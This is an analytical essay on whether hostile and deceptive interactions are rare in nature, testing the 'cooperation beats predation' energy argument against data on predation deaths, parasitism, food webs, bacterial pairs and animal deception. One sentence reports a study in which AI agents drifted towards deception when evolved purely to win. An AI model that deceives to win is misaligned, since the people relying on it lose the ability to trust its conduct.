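# Are hostile and deceptive environments rare in nature? The energy argument that cooperation beats predation

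## What does the argument claim, and what would "rare" mean?

According to the energy argument, hostile and deceptive behaviour is rare in nature because hunting, fighting and cheating use up energy, while organisms that help one another get more out of the same supply. Natural selection should therefore favour cooperation over predation. If that is right, an agent that learns from experience, whether an animal or an AI system, can expect to meet few adversaries.

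Parts of the argument are more than a century old and appear in biology, popular science and, more recently, computer simulation. The argument has no standard statement, so the version below is a reconstruction.

1. Hostile and deceptive interactions are a small share of all interactions.
2. Exploitation, meaning any interaction in which one party gains at another's expense, costs the exploiter energy and fitness. (An organism's fitness is its expected contribution of offspring or gene copies to later generations.)
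3. Cooperation yields more for the same energy.
4. Selection therefore favours cooperation.
5. So a learning agent may assume a mostly benign world.

Premise 1 is a claim about numbers, and someone could accept it without considering energy. Premises 2 and 3 concern energy budgets. Premise 4 moves from those budgets to evolution, and is also supposed to explain why premise 1 is true. Premise 5, the conclusion, depends most on premise 1, because a good theory of why adversaries should be few doesn't help an agent that keeps meeting them.

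### The terms

Ecologists sort interactions by their effect on each party. The open textbook chapter *Introduction to Species Interactions*, from LibreTexts, gives the usual scheme of a plus for a gain, a minus for a loss and a zero for no effect.

| Interaction | Effects | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Mutualism | + / + | Algae inside a coral feed it and take nutrients from it |
| Competition | − / − | Mussels and barnacles crowd each other on a tidal shore |
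| Predation, parasitism, herbivory | + / − | A lion kills and eats an antelope |
| Commensalism | + / 0 | A remora rides on a large shark |
| Amensalism | − / 0 | A walking elephant crushes insects |
| Neutralism | 0 / 0 | Two species share a habitat but not their needs |

Predation means killing and eating another organism, in practice another animal, because eating plants is called herbivory. A parasite lives in or on another organism and feeds at its expense, usually without killing it immediately. In competition, organisms reduce each other's access to something both need, so both can lose without either exploiting the other. Mutualism is an interaction between two species that benefits both. Cooperation can also occur within a species, but it includes only behaviour that benefits another organism and that selection favours at least partly because of that benefit. Beetles feed on cow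 dung, but the cow is not cooperating with them, because selection does not favour producing dung for its benefit to beetles.

Deception means causing another organism to respond as if something false were true, to the deceiver's benefit. It does not require intent. An anglerfish wriggles a lump of flesh that looks like a small worm and eats the fish that come to investigate. The definition also includes a plover that pretends to have a broken wing to draw a predator away from its nest. Anyone counting deceptions has to decide whether to group the plover with the anglerfish.

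A strategy is evolutionarily stable if no rare alternative can invade once nearly everyone uses it. Suppose E(A, B) is the fitness payoff to an individual that plays A against one that plays B. A strategy S is then stable if, for every alternative T, either E(S, S) > E(T, S), or E(S, S) = E(T, S) and E(S, T) > E(T, T). This condition compares the payoffs of rare newcomers and residents. It has no term for how well the population does as a whole, so a strategy can be stable even when everyone would be better off if they all dropped it.

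### From Darwin to Margulis

The dispute grew out of the phrase "struggle for existence", which Charles Darwin used in *The Origin of Species* (1859) in what he called a "large and metaphorical sense". It covered two hungry dogs competing for food, but also mistletoe, which depends on birds to spread its seeds. Darwin still thought that killing went on everywhere and that people overlook it. He noted that the songbirds that seem idle live mostly on insects or seeds, and that other animals eat the songbirds, their eggs and their nestlings.

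Thomas Henry Huxley's *The Struggle for Existence in Human Society* (1888) took a harsher view, comparing the animal world to a gladiators' show in which "no quarter is given". But the essay also dismisses as "petulant nonsense" the idea that this is the worst of all worlds, and treats the deer as being as well equipped to escape as the wolf is to pursue.

The reply came from the Russian geographer and anarchist Peter Kropotkin, and it is the source of premises 3 and 4. In *Mutual Aid*, Kropotkin (1902) credited the idea to an 1880 lecture by the zoologist Kessler and argued that mutual aid brings the individual the most welfare "with the least waste of energy". Part of his evidence came from journeys in Siberia and Manchuria, where he looked hard for competition between members of the same species and seldom found it.

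Kropotkin's many cases of mutual aid cannot show that predation is scarce, however, because both can be common at once. He granted that there is "an immense amount of warfare and extermination" between species, and made the case for mutual aid only among animals of the same species or the same society. He thought the relative numbers "extremely difficult to estimate". In the introduction, he explains that the book deliberately shows one side because others had told the opposite story so often. Some of his examples of cooperation even depend on predation, such as horses forming a ring against wolves and wolves hunting in packs.

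The biologist Lynn Margulis, best known for the now widely accepted theory that cells with nuclei arose when different kinds of bacteria merged, extended the argument to cooperation between species. In *Microcosmos*, Margulis and Sagan (1986) wrote that "Life did not take over the globe by combat, but by networking." Their strongest case is the mitochondrion, the part of a cell that uses oxygen to release energy. It descends from bacteria that settled inside other cells and supplied energy and waste disposal in return for food and shelter. But according to an article by Carla Cole based on their work, either the host cells engulfed the bacteria as prey or the bacteria invaded as predators, and an "uneasy alliance" followed. The partnership therefore probably began as exploitation. A defender of the energy argument could cite this as an example of exploitation turning into cooperation. But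 it is weaker evidence of how common cooperation is, because the bacteria that host cells simply digested left no descendants to count.

Popular versions go further than either source. Skeptic's *Evolution Thrives On Cooperation* states premise 4 without exceptions, saying that cooperative relationships are always more prolific than competitive ones and that parasites limit their own spread in the long run by burdening the hosts they depend on. Stephen Jay Gould defended Kropotkin more carefully in *Kropotkin was no crackpot*, writing that reproductive success "works in many modes", with victory in battle as one path and mutual aid as another in other times and contexts. Patrick Bateson, in *The Biological Evolution of Cooperation and Trust*, also argued that one can accept Darwin without seeing animals as ruthlessly competitive. This seems right, but accepting Darwin doesn't commit anyone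 to a peaceful picture either, so premise 4 needs facts about what organisms gain and lose by cooperating or competing.

### Two meanings of "dominates"

The claim that cooperation dominates in nature may mean that cooperation is more frequent. In game theory, however, a strategy dominates another if it does better whatever the other players do. A strategy can be dominant in one sense but not the other.

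The clearest example is a simulation. Jha, Cicala and colleagues (2026), in *Tapes Together Strong*, filled a computer with 16,384 short programs made of random bytes and let them meet in pairs. In each round every program receives 24 units of energy, and every instruction it carries out costs one unit. A program reproduces by writing its own code over its partner's, and the program with more energy gets more of the turns. One available instruction steals. It takes a fixed amount from the partner and delivers 80% of it to the thief, while the remaining 20% vanishes. Take a theft of 16 units and a copying routine of 11 instructions, about the length of an efficient one written by hand. The payoff formula that Jha and colleagues give then yields these changes in a program's energy from one meeting:

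| | Partner does not steal | Partner steals |
|---|---|---|
| **Program does not steal** | 13 | −3 |
| **Program steals** | 25.8 | 9.8 |

A program gains 12.8 more units by stealing, whether or not the other program steals, so stealing is the dominant strategy in game theory. It would also be the evolutionarily stable strategy if fitness were just the energy from a single meeting. But programs that steal stayed a minority, averaging between about 8% and 31% of the programs in trials with thefts of different sizes. Two programs that both steal end up with 19.6 units between them, compared with 26 for two that don't. A pair that has drained its shared supply runs slowly and may stop before either program has finished copying itself. Programs that don't steal save energy from round to round and get more turns later.

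The energy argument works here, at least in a world built to test it, but two details limit how well the result supports premise 5. First, Jha and colleagues call a program cooperative if it does not steal, but it still reproduces by overwriting its partner, so it would be badly wrong to assume that a program's neighbours are harmless. Second, the share of thieves stayed between 17% and 21%, whatever fraction from 25% to 95% a thief kept of what it took. If waste were the whole explanation, thieves should have been clearly rarest when theft was most wasteful. Jha and colleagues also conclude that inefficient stealing is not enough to explain the result.

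A less efficient strategy can also become dominant and stay dominant. Farnam Street's *What Competition in Nature Should Teach Us about Markets* retells the biologist Richard Dawkins's thought experiment about a "Forest of Friendship". Trees spend energy on trunks to reach the light above their neighbours. If they all stayed short, each would save that energy and the forest as a whole would be more efficient. But a tree that stays short alone ends up in the shade, so selection favours growing tall. Premise 3 is true of this forest, but premise 4 is false. Even when cooperation yields more, selection favours it only if some mechanism keeps the gains away from those who do not cooperate.

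Heller and Mohlin (2019), in *Coevolution of Deception and Preferences*, model a condition of this kind mathematically. In their model, individuals can incur a cost to gain greater cognitive ability, which sometimes lets them deceive less sophisticated opponents about their preferences and intentions. Under some mild assumptions, an efficient outcome is stable if and only if what an individual gains by deviating alone is smaller than the effective cost of deception. Premise 2 therefore needs this cost to exceed the gain, not just to exist, and whether it does will depend on the case.

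Exploitation sometimes saves energy. *Costly hide and seek pays* (2014) points out that a cuckoo that lays its egg in another bird's nest avoids the work of raising the chick. Cooperators waste energy too. Dawkins (2009) notes in *The Greatest Show on Earth* that "no energy transaction is ever perfectly efficient", and that holds for a bee drinking nectar as much as for a lion eating an antelope. Deception, like cooperation, can also be called "dominant". *Evolving Deception* (2026) uses the word for deception, which AI agents drifted towards when they evolved purely to win.

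### What "rare" counts

In everyday use, "dominates" means "is more frequent". Frequency has to be counted in some unit, and the result depends heavily on which unit is used. In an invented example, a plain has 1,000 herbivores of one species and 10 predators of another. Each predator kills 30 herbivores a year, 300 in total. Including those kills, 500 herbivores die each year, and births replace them.

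Suppose also that one chase in five succeeds and that each chase lasts four minutes. The predators then make 1,500 chases a year, or one and a half for each herbivore, so the average herbivore spends six minutes a year running from them. Suppose each herbivore also meets other herbivores 20 times a day and eats 1,000 units of plant energy a year, and that a carcass holds 50 units.

| What one counts | Predation's share |
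|---|---|
| Species: 1 of 2 is a predator | 50% |
| Individuals: 10 of 1,010 are predators | 1% |
| Time: 6 minutes of a herbivore's year | 0.001% |
| Encounters: 1.5 of about 7,300 in a herbivore's year | 0.02% |
| Energy: 15,000 of 1,015,000 units that animals eat | 1.5% |
| Deaths: 300 of 500 herbivores | 60% |

All six figures describe the same plain, but the largest is more than 50,000 times the smallest. A writer can make nature look peaceful by quoting the minutes, or like Huxley's arena by quoting the deaths, without saying anything false.

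The answer also depends on what counts as exploitation. If herbivory counts, as the plain meaning of "one party gains at another's expense" suggests, then all the energy in the example passes by exploitation, because every animal on the plain lives by eating other organisms. The choice of total matters too, since an ecologist who includes neutral pairs, species that share a habitat and never affect each other, can make any kind of interaction look rare.

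The right unit depends on the premise. Selection works through survival and reproduction, so premise 4 depends heavily on deaths, especially of animals that have yet to breed, and hardly at all on minutes. LibreTexts similarly notes that a single interaction in predation or pollination is short but has an extremely lasting influence on the evolution of both partners. Predation can also control how many animals there are. Darwin thought that a species' average numbers very often depend on how many of its members other animals eat, rather than on how much food it can find.

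For premise 5, the encounter seems like the natural unit for measuring rarity, because agents learn from encounters. But an agent that cares about its future has to weigh each encounter by how much it could lose. Half the herbivores on the plain die each year, so the average one lives about two years. Almost everything it experiences in that time would teach it that the plain is safe, yet it is chased three times, for twelve minutes in all, and has a 60% chance of dying in one of those chases.

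Another weakness of low counts as evidence is that herbivores grazing in the open may meet few predators at close quarters because they keep watch. If they stopped watching because attacks were rare, attacks would become more common. Keeping watch also takes time and food from them on days when no predator comes near, and a count of attacks doesn't include those losses.

### Harsh and adversarial environments

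Suppose that 200 herbivores a year on the same plain also die of causes other than predation, namely cold, drought and accidents. A death from frost is no better for the animal than a death from a predator, but the difference matters for premise 5 because frost does not adapt when a herbivore grows a thicker coat. An environment is harsh if it is dangerous but does not adapt to the agent, and adversarial if another party adapts its behaviour to profit from the agent's errors.

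Darwin already drew this distinction. He wrote that a plant at the edge of a desert is said to struggle against drought, but is more properly called dependent on moisture. In the Arctic, on snow-capped summits and in absolute deserts, he wrote, the struggle for life is "almost exclusively with the elements". This affects how far Kropotkin's observations generalize, because the main causes of death he saw in northern Asia were snowstorms, late frosts and floods, in a region with few animals. Darwin, too, would have expected little struggle between organisms in such conditions. Kropotkin did report the same lack of competition along the Amur and Usuri rivers, where animals were abundant, but again this was competition within a species.

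The mathematician Norbert Wiener made a similar distinction in 1950, in a passage that *Norbert Wiener's Animal/Machine* quotes. He called disorganization the scientist's arch-enemy and asked whether it was a Manichaean devil, "a contrary force opposed to order", or an Augustinian one, which is only the absence of order.

Suppose an animal uses 100 paths equally often and checks 99 of them for danger. If rocks fall on the paths at random, neglecting one path exposes the animal to 1% of the rockfalls. But a predator that discovers the unchecked path will wait there, and that path may then account for nearly every successful attack. Past frequency is therefore a fair guide to future risk from rocks but not from predators, because a predator's attacks shift to wherever the animal is careless. The predator doesn't need to be clever, since selection can produce the same exploitation over generations,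 as it did with the anglerfish's lure.

Harsh conditions such as drought do not adapt, but they can create adversaries that do. Darwin argued that climate acts chiefly by reducing food, which makes animals that live on the same food compete with one another.

"Mostly benign" in premise 5 therefore has to mean "mostly free of parties that adapt to the agent's errors", not "mostly safe". Siberia in winter is deadly but may be benign in this sense, while a mild pasture with one patient predator is not. Even where premise 1 is true, it cannot alone show that an environment is benign, because it is about how often animals are exploited when they are on guard. An agent that acts on premise 5 stops guarding against exploitation, so others gain more from exploiting it than from exploiting those animals.

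## How common are predation, parasitism and competition beside mutualism?

Nobody has counted every interaction between organisms in even one habitat, so any test of premise 1, that hostile and deceptive interactions are a small share of the total, has to use partial counts. Biologists have recorded how animals die, how many species live as parasites, which species eat which, and whether pairs of bacteria help or harm each other. The counts of deaths and feeding links leave out mutualism, so they can show that exploitation is common but not that it is more common than mutualism.

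### Deaths

Radio tags give the best evidence of how wild land animals die, because researchers can search for the carcass of every tagged animal. *Cause-specific mortality of the world's terrestrial vertebrates* (Hill, DeVault and Belant, 2019) combined 1,114 tagging studies from 1970 to 2018, which followed 120,657 mammals, birds, reptiles and amphibians of 305 species. Researchers identified the cause of 42,755 of the 48,791 deaths recorded. Predators caused 55% of those 42,755 deaths, and legal hunting caused 17%. No other cause, including disease, starvation, accidents and vehicles, reached 10%.

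The 55% leaves out about 6,000 deaths of unknown cause. Predators' share of all deaths is 48% if they caused none of these and 61% if they caused all of them. People directly caused 28% of the deaths of known cause, and predators caused about three quarters of the rest. Premise 1 is therefore false for tagged land vertebrates when measured by deaths.

Those animals are a skewed sample. North American studies make up 85% of the data and African ones less than 2%. Carnivores and even-toed hoofed animals such as deer account for 53% of the studies, while bats and primates are missing. Much of the early research concerned game animals, so Hill and colleagues think the data may overstate deaths caused by people. The sample also leans towards large species, and among adult mammals, larger ones were less likely to die from predation. Both biases suggest that 55% is too low for a typical land vertebrate.

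Other biases could make the share too high. Researchers have to trap animals to tag them, and bold animals may be easier for both researchers and predators to catch. People also cause some of the predation. In Florida, for example, feral cats were the main killers of the endangered Lower Keys marsh rabbit. The share also varies a lot between groups. Among adult mammals in North America, people caused 55% of deaths and all natural causes 45%, so predation must have caused less than half.

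The biggest gap in the tagging data is deaths early in life, which matter most to premise 4. Among mammals, the young were more likely than adults to die from predation, but a radio collar usually has to weigh less than 5% of its wearer, which rules out very small animals. Hill and colleagues' data also contain no eggs, fish or invertebrates. If a female frog lays 2,000 eggs in her life and the population is stable, on average two survive to breed and 1,998 die, most of them long before they could carry a tag. Predators eat many eggs and tadpoles, but drying ponds and disease also kill them, and tagging cannot show how many die from each cause.

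Tagging studies also tend to miss the role of hunger in deaths. Beltran, Yanco and colleagues, in *A framework for understanding how and why animals die*, distinguish the event that kills an animal from the reason it was vulnerable. Researchers who find a deer killed by wolves will probably record predation, even if the deer was already starving or sick. Animals in poor condition take more risks to find food, so predators catch more of them, and starvation is seldom recorded as the cause. A record of starvation can also hide a parasite. Bats with white-nose syndrome, a fungal disease, starve because the infection disrupts their hibernation and uses up their fat.

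We therefore can't treat the 55% as the share of animals that would have survived without predators. Beltran and colleagues note that starvation can become the main cause of death among plant-eaters where top predators are absent, and that when predators return, predation rises and starvation falls. But a predator is still an adversary when its prey is hungry, because wolves benefit when a hungry deer makes the mistake of feeding in a dangerous place.

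However, death records alone cannot show how common predation is compared with mutualism. A bird may survive the winter by eating berries and spread the plant's seeds in return, but a study that records only deaths would miss this. A fair comparison would also need the number of animals that survived because another species helped them, which tagging studies don't measure.

### Parasitic ways of life

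Parasites kill fewer of their victims outright than predators do, so counts of deaths understate how common parasitism is. Another measure is how many times parasitism has evolved. Viney (2017), in *How Can We Understand the Genomic Basis of Nematode Parasitism?*, reports that it evolved at least 200 separate times among animals, in 15 phyla, the main divisions of the animal kingdom. Zoologists generally recognize about 35 phyla, according to *Gene expression profiles of dicyemid life-cycle stages*.

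Parasitism has arisen very unevenly across animal groups. *Origins and Diversification of Myiasis Across Blowflies* (Cardoso, Cunha and colleagues, 2025) reports that flies account for 60 of its origins. Nematodes, or roundworms, account for up to 18, while starfish and their relatives have never produced a parasite.

The evolution of blowflies suggests why the step to parasitism is sometimes easy. Cardoso and colleagues used the maggot diets of 61 species and their family tree to infer what their ancestors ate. The earliest blowflies probably fed on carcasses or on dead tissue in wounds. Some species can live on either dead or living animals, and this flexibility seems to have been the stepping stone to maggots that need a living host. Viney argues that parasitism is so common because hosts are rich patches of food. Poulin and Randhawa (2013), in *Evolution of parasitism along convergent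 lines*, add that separate parasitic lineages have converged on only six general strategies, such as castrating the host or taking small meals from many hosts.

If exploitation were usually a losing strategy, as premises 2 to 4 suggest, it would be hard to explain why so many unrelated animals evolved it and kept it. But the number of origins is weak evidence about premise 1. The 200 origins are spread over the whole history of animals, and each may have led to one species or to thousands. Mutualism has also evolved many times, so the 200 origins can't show which is more common without a similar count for mutualism.

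Estimates of how many species are parasites vary widely. *Production of a reference transcriptome and transcriptomic database (EdwardsiellaBase)*, a paper on a parasitic sea anemone, cites an estimate that parasitic species outnumber free-living ones by perhaps four to one, which would make them 80% of all species. It also reports that less than 1% of the 1.5 million named species are known parasites. That would be fewer than 15,000 species, which looks too low. Plant-parasitic roundworms alone account for about 4,100 species, according to Holterman, Karegar and colleagues (2017) in *Disparate gain and loss of parasitic abilities among nematode lineages*.

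Surveys of particular habitats are more reliable, because researchers look for parasites and free-living species in the same place. *Parasites Affect Food Web Structure Primarily through Increased Diversity and Complexity* (Dunne, Lafferty and colleagues, 2013) covers seven coastal food webs (maps of who eats whom). Parasites made up 15% to 38% of the groups of species in each web. *Parasites in kelp-forest food webs increase food-chain length, complexity, and specialization* (Morton and Lafferty, 2022) lists 433 parasites among 918 species, or 47%, in the kelp forests off Santa Barbara, California.

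These figures are probably too low, since they cover only parasitic animals. Moore, Siwertsson and colleagues (2024) point out in *Parasites alter food-web topology of a subarctic lake food web* that protozoans, fungi, bacteria and viruses probably infect most of the species in their Norwegian lake, but few people have studied them there. So parasites are certainly not a small share of species, though the claim that they are the majority still depends on estimates of undescribed species. The share of species that are parasites also doesn't measure how often hosts are infected, because a parasite species can be rare.

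### Links in food webs

Ecologists can also count the links in a food web, where one link means that one species feeds on another. Morton and Lafferty cite an earlier finding that parasites may take part in about 75% of links. That figure depends on how ecologists count parasites eaten along with their hosts, so it does not mean that most feeding is parasitic. A fish that eats a snail infected with flukes also swallows the flukes. If the flukes die, an ecologist can record one link, from fish to snail, or add a second, from fish to fluke.

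| Food web | Free-living species eats another | Parasite feeds on host | Predator eats parasite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven coastal webs, parasites inside prey left out | 42–78% | 13–38% | 0–21% |
| Seven coastal webs, parasites inside prey included | 26–60% | 1–23% | 27–52% |
| Kelp forest, parasites inside prey left out | 76% | 24% | – |
| Kelp forest, parasites inside prey included | 42% | 14% | 44% |

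In the coastal webs, parasites that feed on other parasites account for the remaining links, always under 10%. Parasites take part in 24% of the kelp-forest links by the first method and 58% by the second, although nothing in the forest has changed. In most of the added links the parasite is the victim. Dunne and colleagues found that ordinary predation links outnumbered ordinary parasitism links in every web but one, Bahia Falsa, and there only after they had merged species with the same food and the same enemies. Parasites are therefore involved in a great many links, but predators and grazers have more links as exploiters. (The first column includes animals that eat plants or dead matter, so it is wider than predation in the sense used here.)

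By Morton and Lafferty's totals, the average free-living species in the kelp forest has roughly 17 kinds of eater and between five and six kinds of parasite. The food web covers a whole stretch of coast, so no single fish or snail meets them all. About half the free-living species, mostly plants and algae, have no recorded parasites. Top predators have few predators of their own but many parasites, which matters for premise 5 because an animal that nothing hunts may still live among exploiters.

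A food web cannot show that exploitation outnumbers mutualism, because it records only feeding links. It omits a cleaner fish's service to its client and the nutrients a coral and its algae exchange, except where one partner eats the other. It also counts each link once, whether the meal happens every hour or once a year. Food webs show that many species exploit many others, which makes premise 1 doubtful, but they don't contain the total that premise 1 refers to.

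### Plants and their partners

The best figures for mutualism come from plants. Botanists usually estimate that 80% to 90% of land plant species have mycorrhizas, partnerships in which fungi in or around the roots supply minerals and receive sugar. Estimates suggest that animals pollinate close to 90% of flowering plants. By this measure mutualism is normal, and Kropotkin and Margulis were right to think that accounts of nature as a battle leave out a great deal.

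But the measure is the share of species with at least one partner of a certain kind, and by that measure parasitism is even more common. Viney writes that nematodes alone parasitize every species of animal and plant. A high figure for one kind of interaction doesn't mean a low figure for the others, because the same species can count toward several. An oak has fungi on its roots, caterpillars on its leaves and other oaks competing for its light, so it counts toward mutualism, herbivory and competition.

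Mutualism looks more common when interactions are measured by how long they last. Root fungi trade with a tree for months, and the mitochondria in its cells work for as long as the tree lives. An organism probably spends far more of its life in contact with mutualists than with predators. But parasites can also stay for life, and measuring by time made predation look negligible on the invented plain, even though it was the main cause of death there.

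### Pairs of bacteria

Bacteria allow a fairer test, because researchers can grow two strains separately and then together to see which of them gains. Unlike a food web, such an experiment can detect mutual benefit, harm and no effect.

Most of these experiments have found more harmful interactions than helpful ones. *Functional and ecological drivers of bacterial interactions in glacier-fed stream biofilms* (Gonzalez Mateu, Peter and colleagues, 2026) summarizes studies of bacteria from soils, plants, water-filled tree holes and animal guts, in which between 39% and 89% of interactions were competitive. *Bacterial species rarely work together* (Palmer and Foster) concludes that negative interactions prevail by standard ecological measures, and that interactions benefiting both species are typically rare.

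Kamrad, Aulakh and colleagues (2026), in *Interspecies interactions drive bacterial proteome reorganization and emergent metabolism*, grew 15 species of gut bacteria in 104 different pairs and counted any change in growth of more than 10% as an effect. In 35% of pairs, both species grew less than they did alone. In 24%, one grew less and the other was unaffected, and in 36%, one grew more while the other grew less. Two pairs were commensal, meaning one species grew more and the other was unaffected, and only one pair was mutualistic.

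Some gains were large, and one species, *Lacrimispora saccharolytica*, grew to more than twice its usual density beside the right partner. But nearly all the gains occurred in pairs where the other species lost. This helps explain how reports that bacteria often benefit from each other can be true even though mutualism is rare. *Microbial Interaction is Among the Key Factors for Isolation* reviews work by Kehe and colleagues, who measured 180,408 interactions among 20 soil bacteria on 40 carbon sources. Positive effects were common, but usually one strain gained at the other's expense.

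Other experiments have found less competition. *Systematic Evaluation of Biotic and Abiotic Factors in Antifungal Microorganism Screening*, a search for microbes that could protect against harmful fungi, classed 73% of its first 2,463 interactions as neutral, 15% as cooperative and 12% as competitive. The difference between the cooperative and competitive shares was not statistically significant. Premise 1 holds fairly well for these microbes, since most interactions were neutral, but there is little sign that cooperation dominates.

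### Why the bacterial studies disagree

Part of the disagreement over how common competition is comes from how it is defined. Gonzalez Mateu and colleagues grew 24 strains from a Swiss glacier-fed stream in all 276 possible pairs and could classify 242 of them. They called a pair competitive if one strain ended up with at least 75% of the cells, and coexisting otherwise. By that rule, 63% of pairs competed and 37% coexisted. Half the pairs coexisted with a cutoff of 80%, but only about a fifth did with a cutoff of 65%.

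Their rule concerns each strain's final share, while Kamrad and colleagues compared each species' growth in company with its growth alone. In a computer simulation, Solowiej-Wedderburn, Pentz and colleagues (2025, *Competition and cooperation*) call a pair competitive if at least one partner has to grow more slowly in company, and cooperative if both can grow faster. The table applies all three definitions to invented pairs, assuming that growth rates change in the same direction as final numbers.

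| Numbers alone → together | Kamrad and colleagues | Gonzalez Mateu and colleagues | Solowiej-Wedderburn and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: 100 → 130; B: 20 → 30 | Mutualism | Competition | Cooperation |
| A: 100 → 50; B: 100 → 50 | Competition | Coexistence | Competition |
| A: 100 → 120; B: 100 → 60 | Exploitation | Coexistence | Competition |

The first pair counts as competitive in the stream study even though both strains gain, and the second counts as coexisting even though both lose half their numbers. The 63% and 37% figures therefore do not measure harm and mutualism, respectively. The third pair matters for the energy argument because classing every pair with a loser as competitive makes it impossible to distinguish exploitation from a struggle over food that hurts both sides.

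What the bacteria eat also affects how they interact. In the antifungal study's second set of experiments, 12% of interactions were cooperative in one growth medium and 3% in another. In a closed vessel the food runs out, so any partner that eats the same food leaves less of it, and Kamrad and colleagues link this to the many negative interactions they found. In *Carbon source diversity shapes bacterial interspecies interactions*, the researchers deliberately set the total amount of food at a level that had limited growth in many of their earlier tests. Closed vessels can also favour cooperation, because waste products that one strain makes and another can eat build up instead of washing away.

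The starting ratio of two species can change how they interact. *The initial inoculation ratio regulates bacterial coculture interactions and metabolic capacity* reports on only two species, *Escherichia coli* and *Pseudomonas putida*, grown together on many carbon sources. When they started in equal numbers, 25% of the interactions were negative and 46% positive. When one species started with a thousandfold advantage, 62% were negative and 7% positive, and when the other had the advantage, 11% were negative and 30% positive. The results of a survey that starts every pair at one to one therefore depend partly on that ratio.

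Mutualism may be more common than one pair in 104, probably most of all because these experiments tend to leave out strains that depend on a partner for some nutrient. Researchers need bacteria that can grow alone so they can compare growth alone with growth together. Dependent strains are common in nature, but Gonzalez Mateu and colleagues had none in their collection and think they may have underestimated how often bacteria feed each other. They still found signs of feeding when they grew strains in liquid that another strain had already used. Although 57% of the cultures grew less than in fresh liquid, 13% grew significantly more.

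### The same pairs in other surroundings

Solowiej-Wedderburn and colleagues used metabolic models of bacteria, which let them vary the surroundings far more than any laboratory could. Each model lists the chemical reactions that a strain's genes make possible, and a computer uses it to calculate how fast the strain could grow on a given set of nutrients. The researchers drew 10,000 random pairs from each of two collections, AGORA and CarveMe. AGORA has models of 818 strains from the human gut, and CarveMe has models of 5,587 strains from many habitats.

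Each model has a default set of nutrients on which its strain can grow. When the researchers put two strains together on their combined defaults, 49% of the gut pairs and 59% of the CarveMe pairs had no effect on each other. Only 2% of the gut pairs and 0% of the CarveMe pairs were cooperative. This low rate of cooperation is not very surprising, because the combined defaults already contain everything both strains need, which leaves a partner little to supply.

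The researchers then gave each pair random environments containing the few nutrients the pair could not do without, plus 50 or 100 others in limited amounts. They found both competitive and cooperative environments for 67% of the gut pairs and 87% of the CarveMe pairs. More than 99% of pairs could cooperate in at least one environment. Cooperative environments were more common than competitive ones, especially when there were fewer kinds of nutrient. Often one strain could not grow without a substance that the other released.

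Removing a single nutrient could change whether a pair competed or cooperated, though most removals had no effect. The researchers started from an environment where a pair competed and removed the 100 extra nutrients one at a time. On average, about six of these removals turned competition into cooperation for gut pairs, and about three did for CarveMe pairs. When a pair started out cooperating, about one removal led to competition.

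This result gives the energy argument limited support. It suggests that almost any two bacteria can benefit each other, and more readily when food is less varied, which would fit Kropotkin's view that hard conditions bring out mutual aid. But the 67% and 87% are shares of pairs that can both compete and cooperate, not shares of the time that bacteria spend cooperating, and nobody knows how often the random environments resemble a real gut or soil. The definitions also favor cooperation, because it requires only that both strains can grow faster, while competition requires that one must lose. The simulation also covers food but not poisons, and in the stream experiments the strains that beat the most rivals tended to release the widest range of substances, including molecules that take up iron before others can get it.

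Gonzalez Mateu and colleagues expected mostly positive interactions among bacteria from the stream because conditions there are so harsh, but most of the pairs they tested were competitive. The culture medium was richer and steadier than the stream, so the result doesn't refute the simulation. It also doesn't support the idea that bacteria from harsh places are generally cooperative.

The benefits in the simulation also need not be cooperation in the strict sense. Many of the CarveMe strains may never have met, and a strain that lives on another's waste benefits as the beetle does from cow dung. This is a problem for premise 4 in particular, because mutual benefit between strains that have never met can't be evidence that selection has favoured helping.

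Among bacteria, the evidence supports only a weak form of Premise 1. Two microbes most often had no effect on each other in the simulated defaults and in the antifungal study, but this almost never happened in Kamrad and colleagues' gut pairs. Much of the harm is competition for food. A strain that eats the same sugar as its neighbour is a rival but not an adversary, because it does not need to exploit the neighbour's mistakes. A count from one setting is also a poor guide to another, because in the simulation two strains that have helped each other can begin to compete when a single nutrient disappears, even if neither has evolved or changed its strategy.

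## How common is deception?

Premise 1 covers deceptive interactions as well as hostile ones, and counts of deaths, feeding links and bacterial growth miss most deception. Nobody has a census of deception, even for a single habitat, partly because a trick good enough to fool its victim will often fool a biologist too. Graham (2021), in *Honest and Dishonest Communication in Crayfish*, notes that dishonest signals are hard to tell from honest ones because they work only if they go undetected. Better instruments can also lower the count. Ackerman, Phillips and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond the various contrivances by which orchids are pollinated*, note that botanists can now detect billionths of a gram of sugar in a flower, so an orchid that seems to cheat its visitors may give them a little sugar.

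The other difficulty is that biologists and philosophers disagree about what to count.

### What counts as deception

Female *Photuris* fireflies imitate the mating flashes of another genus, *Photinus*, and eat the males they attract. This is a standard example of deception, and it fits the definition in Searcy and Nowicki's *The Evolution of Animal Communication* (2005). The male responds in a way that would be appropriate if a mate had sent the flash, his response benefits the sender, and the sender is not a mate. The benefit to the sender distinguishes deception from error, such as a nervous bird's alarm call at a falling branch.

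That definition doesn't require the victim to lose anything, but several others do. Birch (2019), in *Altruistic Deception*, compares them and argues against the requirement, using the example of the pied babbler, a Kalahari bird that lives in family groups. Adults give a "purr call" when they bring food, and nestlings learn to associate the call with food by the age of 14 days. In the days after the young leave the nest, adults also purr just after an alarm call, when they have no food. The fledglings respond as if there were food, and they are safer because they move towards the adult and away from the predator.

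Counting the purr call as deception would add little to the tally, because Birch found only one persuasive example of deception that helps the deceived. It would affect the energy argument even less, because that argument is about exploitation.

Camouflage matters far more. Artiga and Paternotte (2017), in *Deception*, argue that an organism can deceive without sending a signal. Their examples include the sea dragon, a relative of the seahorse that looks like seaweed, and a passion flower with growths that resemble butterfly eggs about to hatch, which *Heliconius* butterflies avoid. Birch leaves fixed camouflage aside because his subject is signals. If camouflage counts, as it does under the definition used so far, then a great many insects, fish and ground-nesting birds deceive every predator that looks straight at them and moves on, and deception is one of the most common things in nature.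 But when a moth looks like bark, this is mostly a problem for animals that eat moths, whereas an ambush predator with the same camouflage is a danger to the moth.

Counting silence as deception could also raise the total. Some biologists consider an animal deceptive if it finds food and doesn't give its usual food call. Searcy and Nowicki disagree, arguing that if an animal calls only when it finds more than it can eat, its call is still a reliable sign of plentiful food, and its silence doesn't break any convention.

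The strictest definition, from the philosophers Don Fallis and Peter Lewis, excludes even the firefly's flash, because it requires a deceptive signal to make the receiver's information less accurate. Suppose a *Photinus* male has a 90% chance of having no female firefly nearby, an 8% chance of a *Photinus* female and a 2% chance of a *Photuris*. If both kinds of female always flash, a flash tells him that a female is there, with an 80% chance of a mate and a 20% chance of a predator. When the flash comes from a *Photuris*, the probability of a *Photuris* has correctly risen from 2% to 20%, so the male is better informed even though she is about to eat him.

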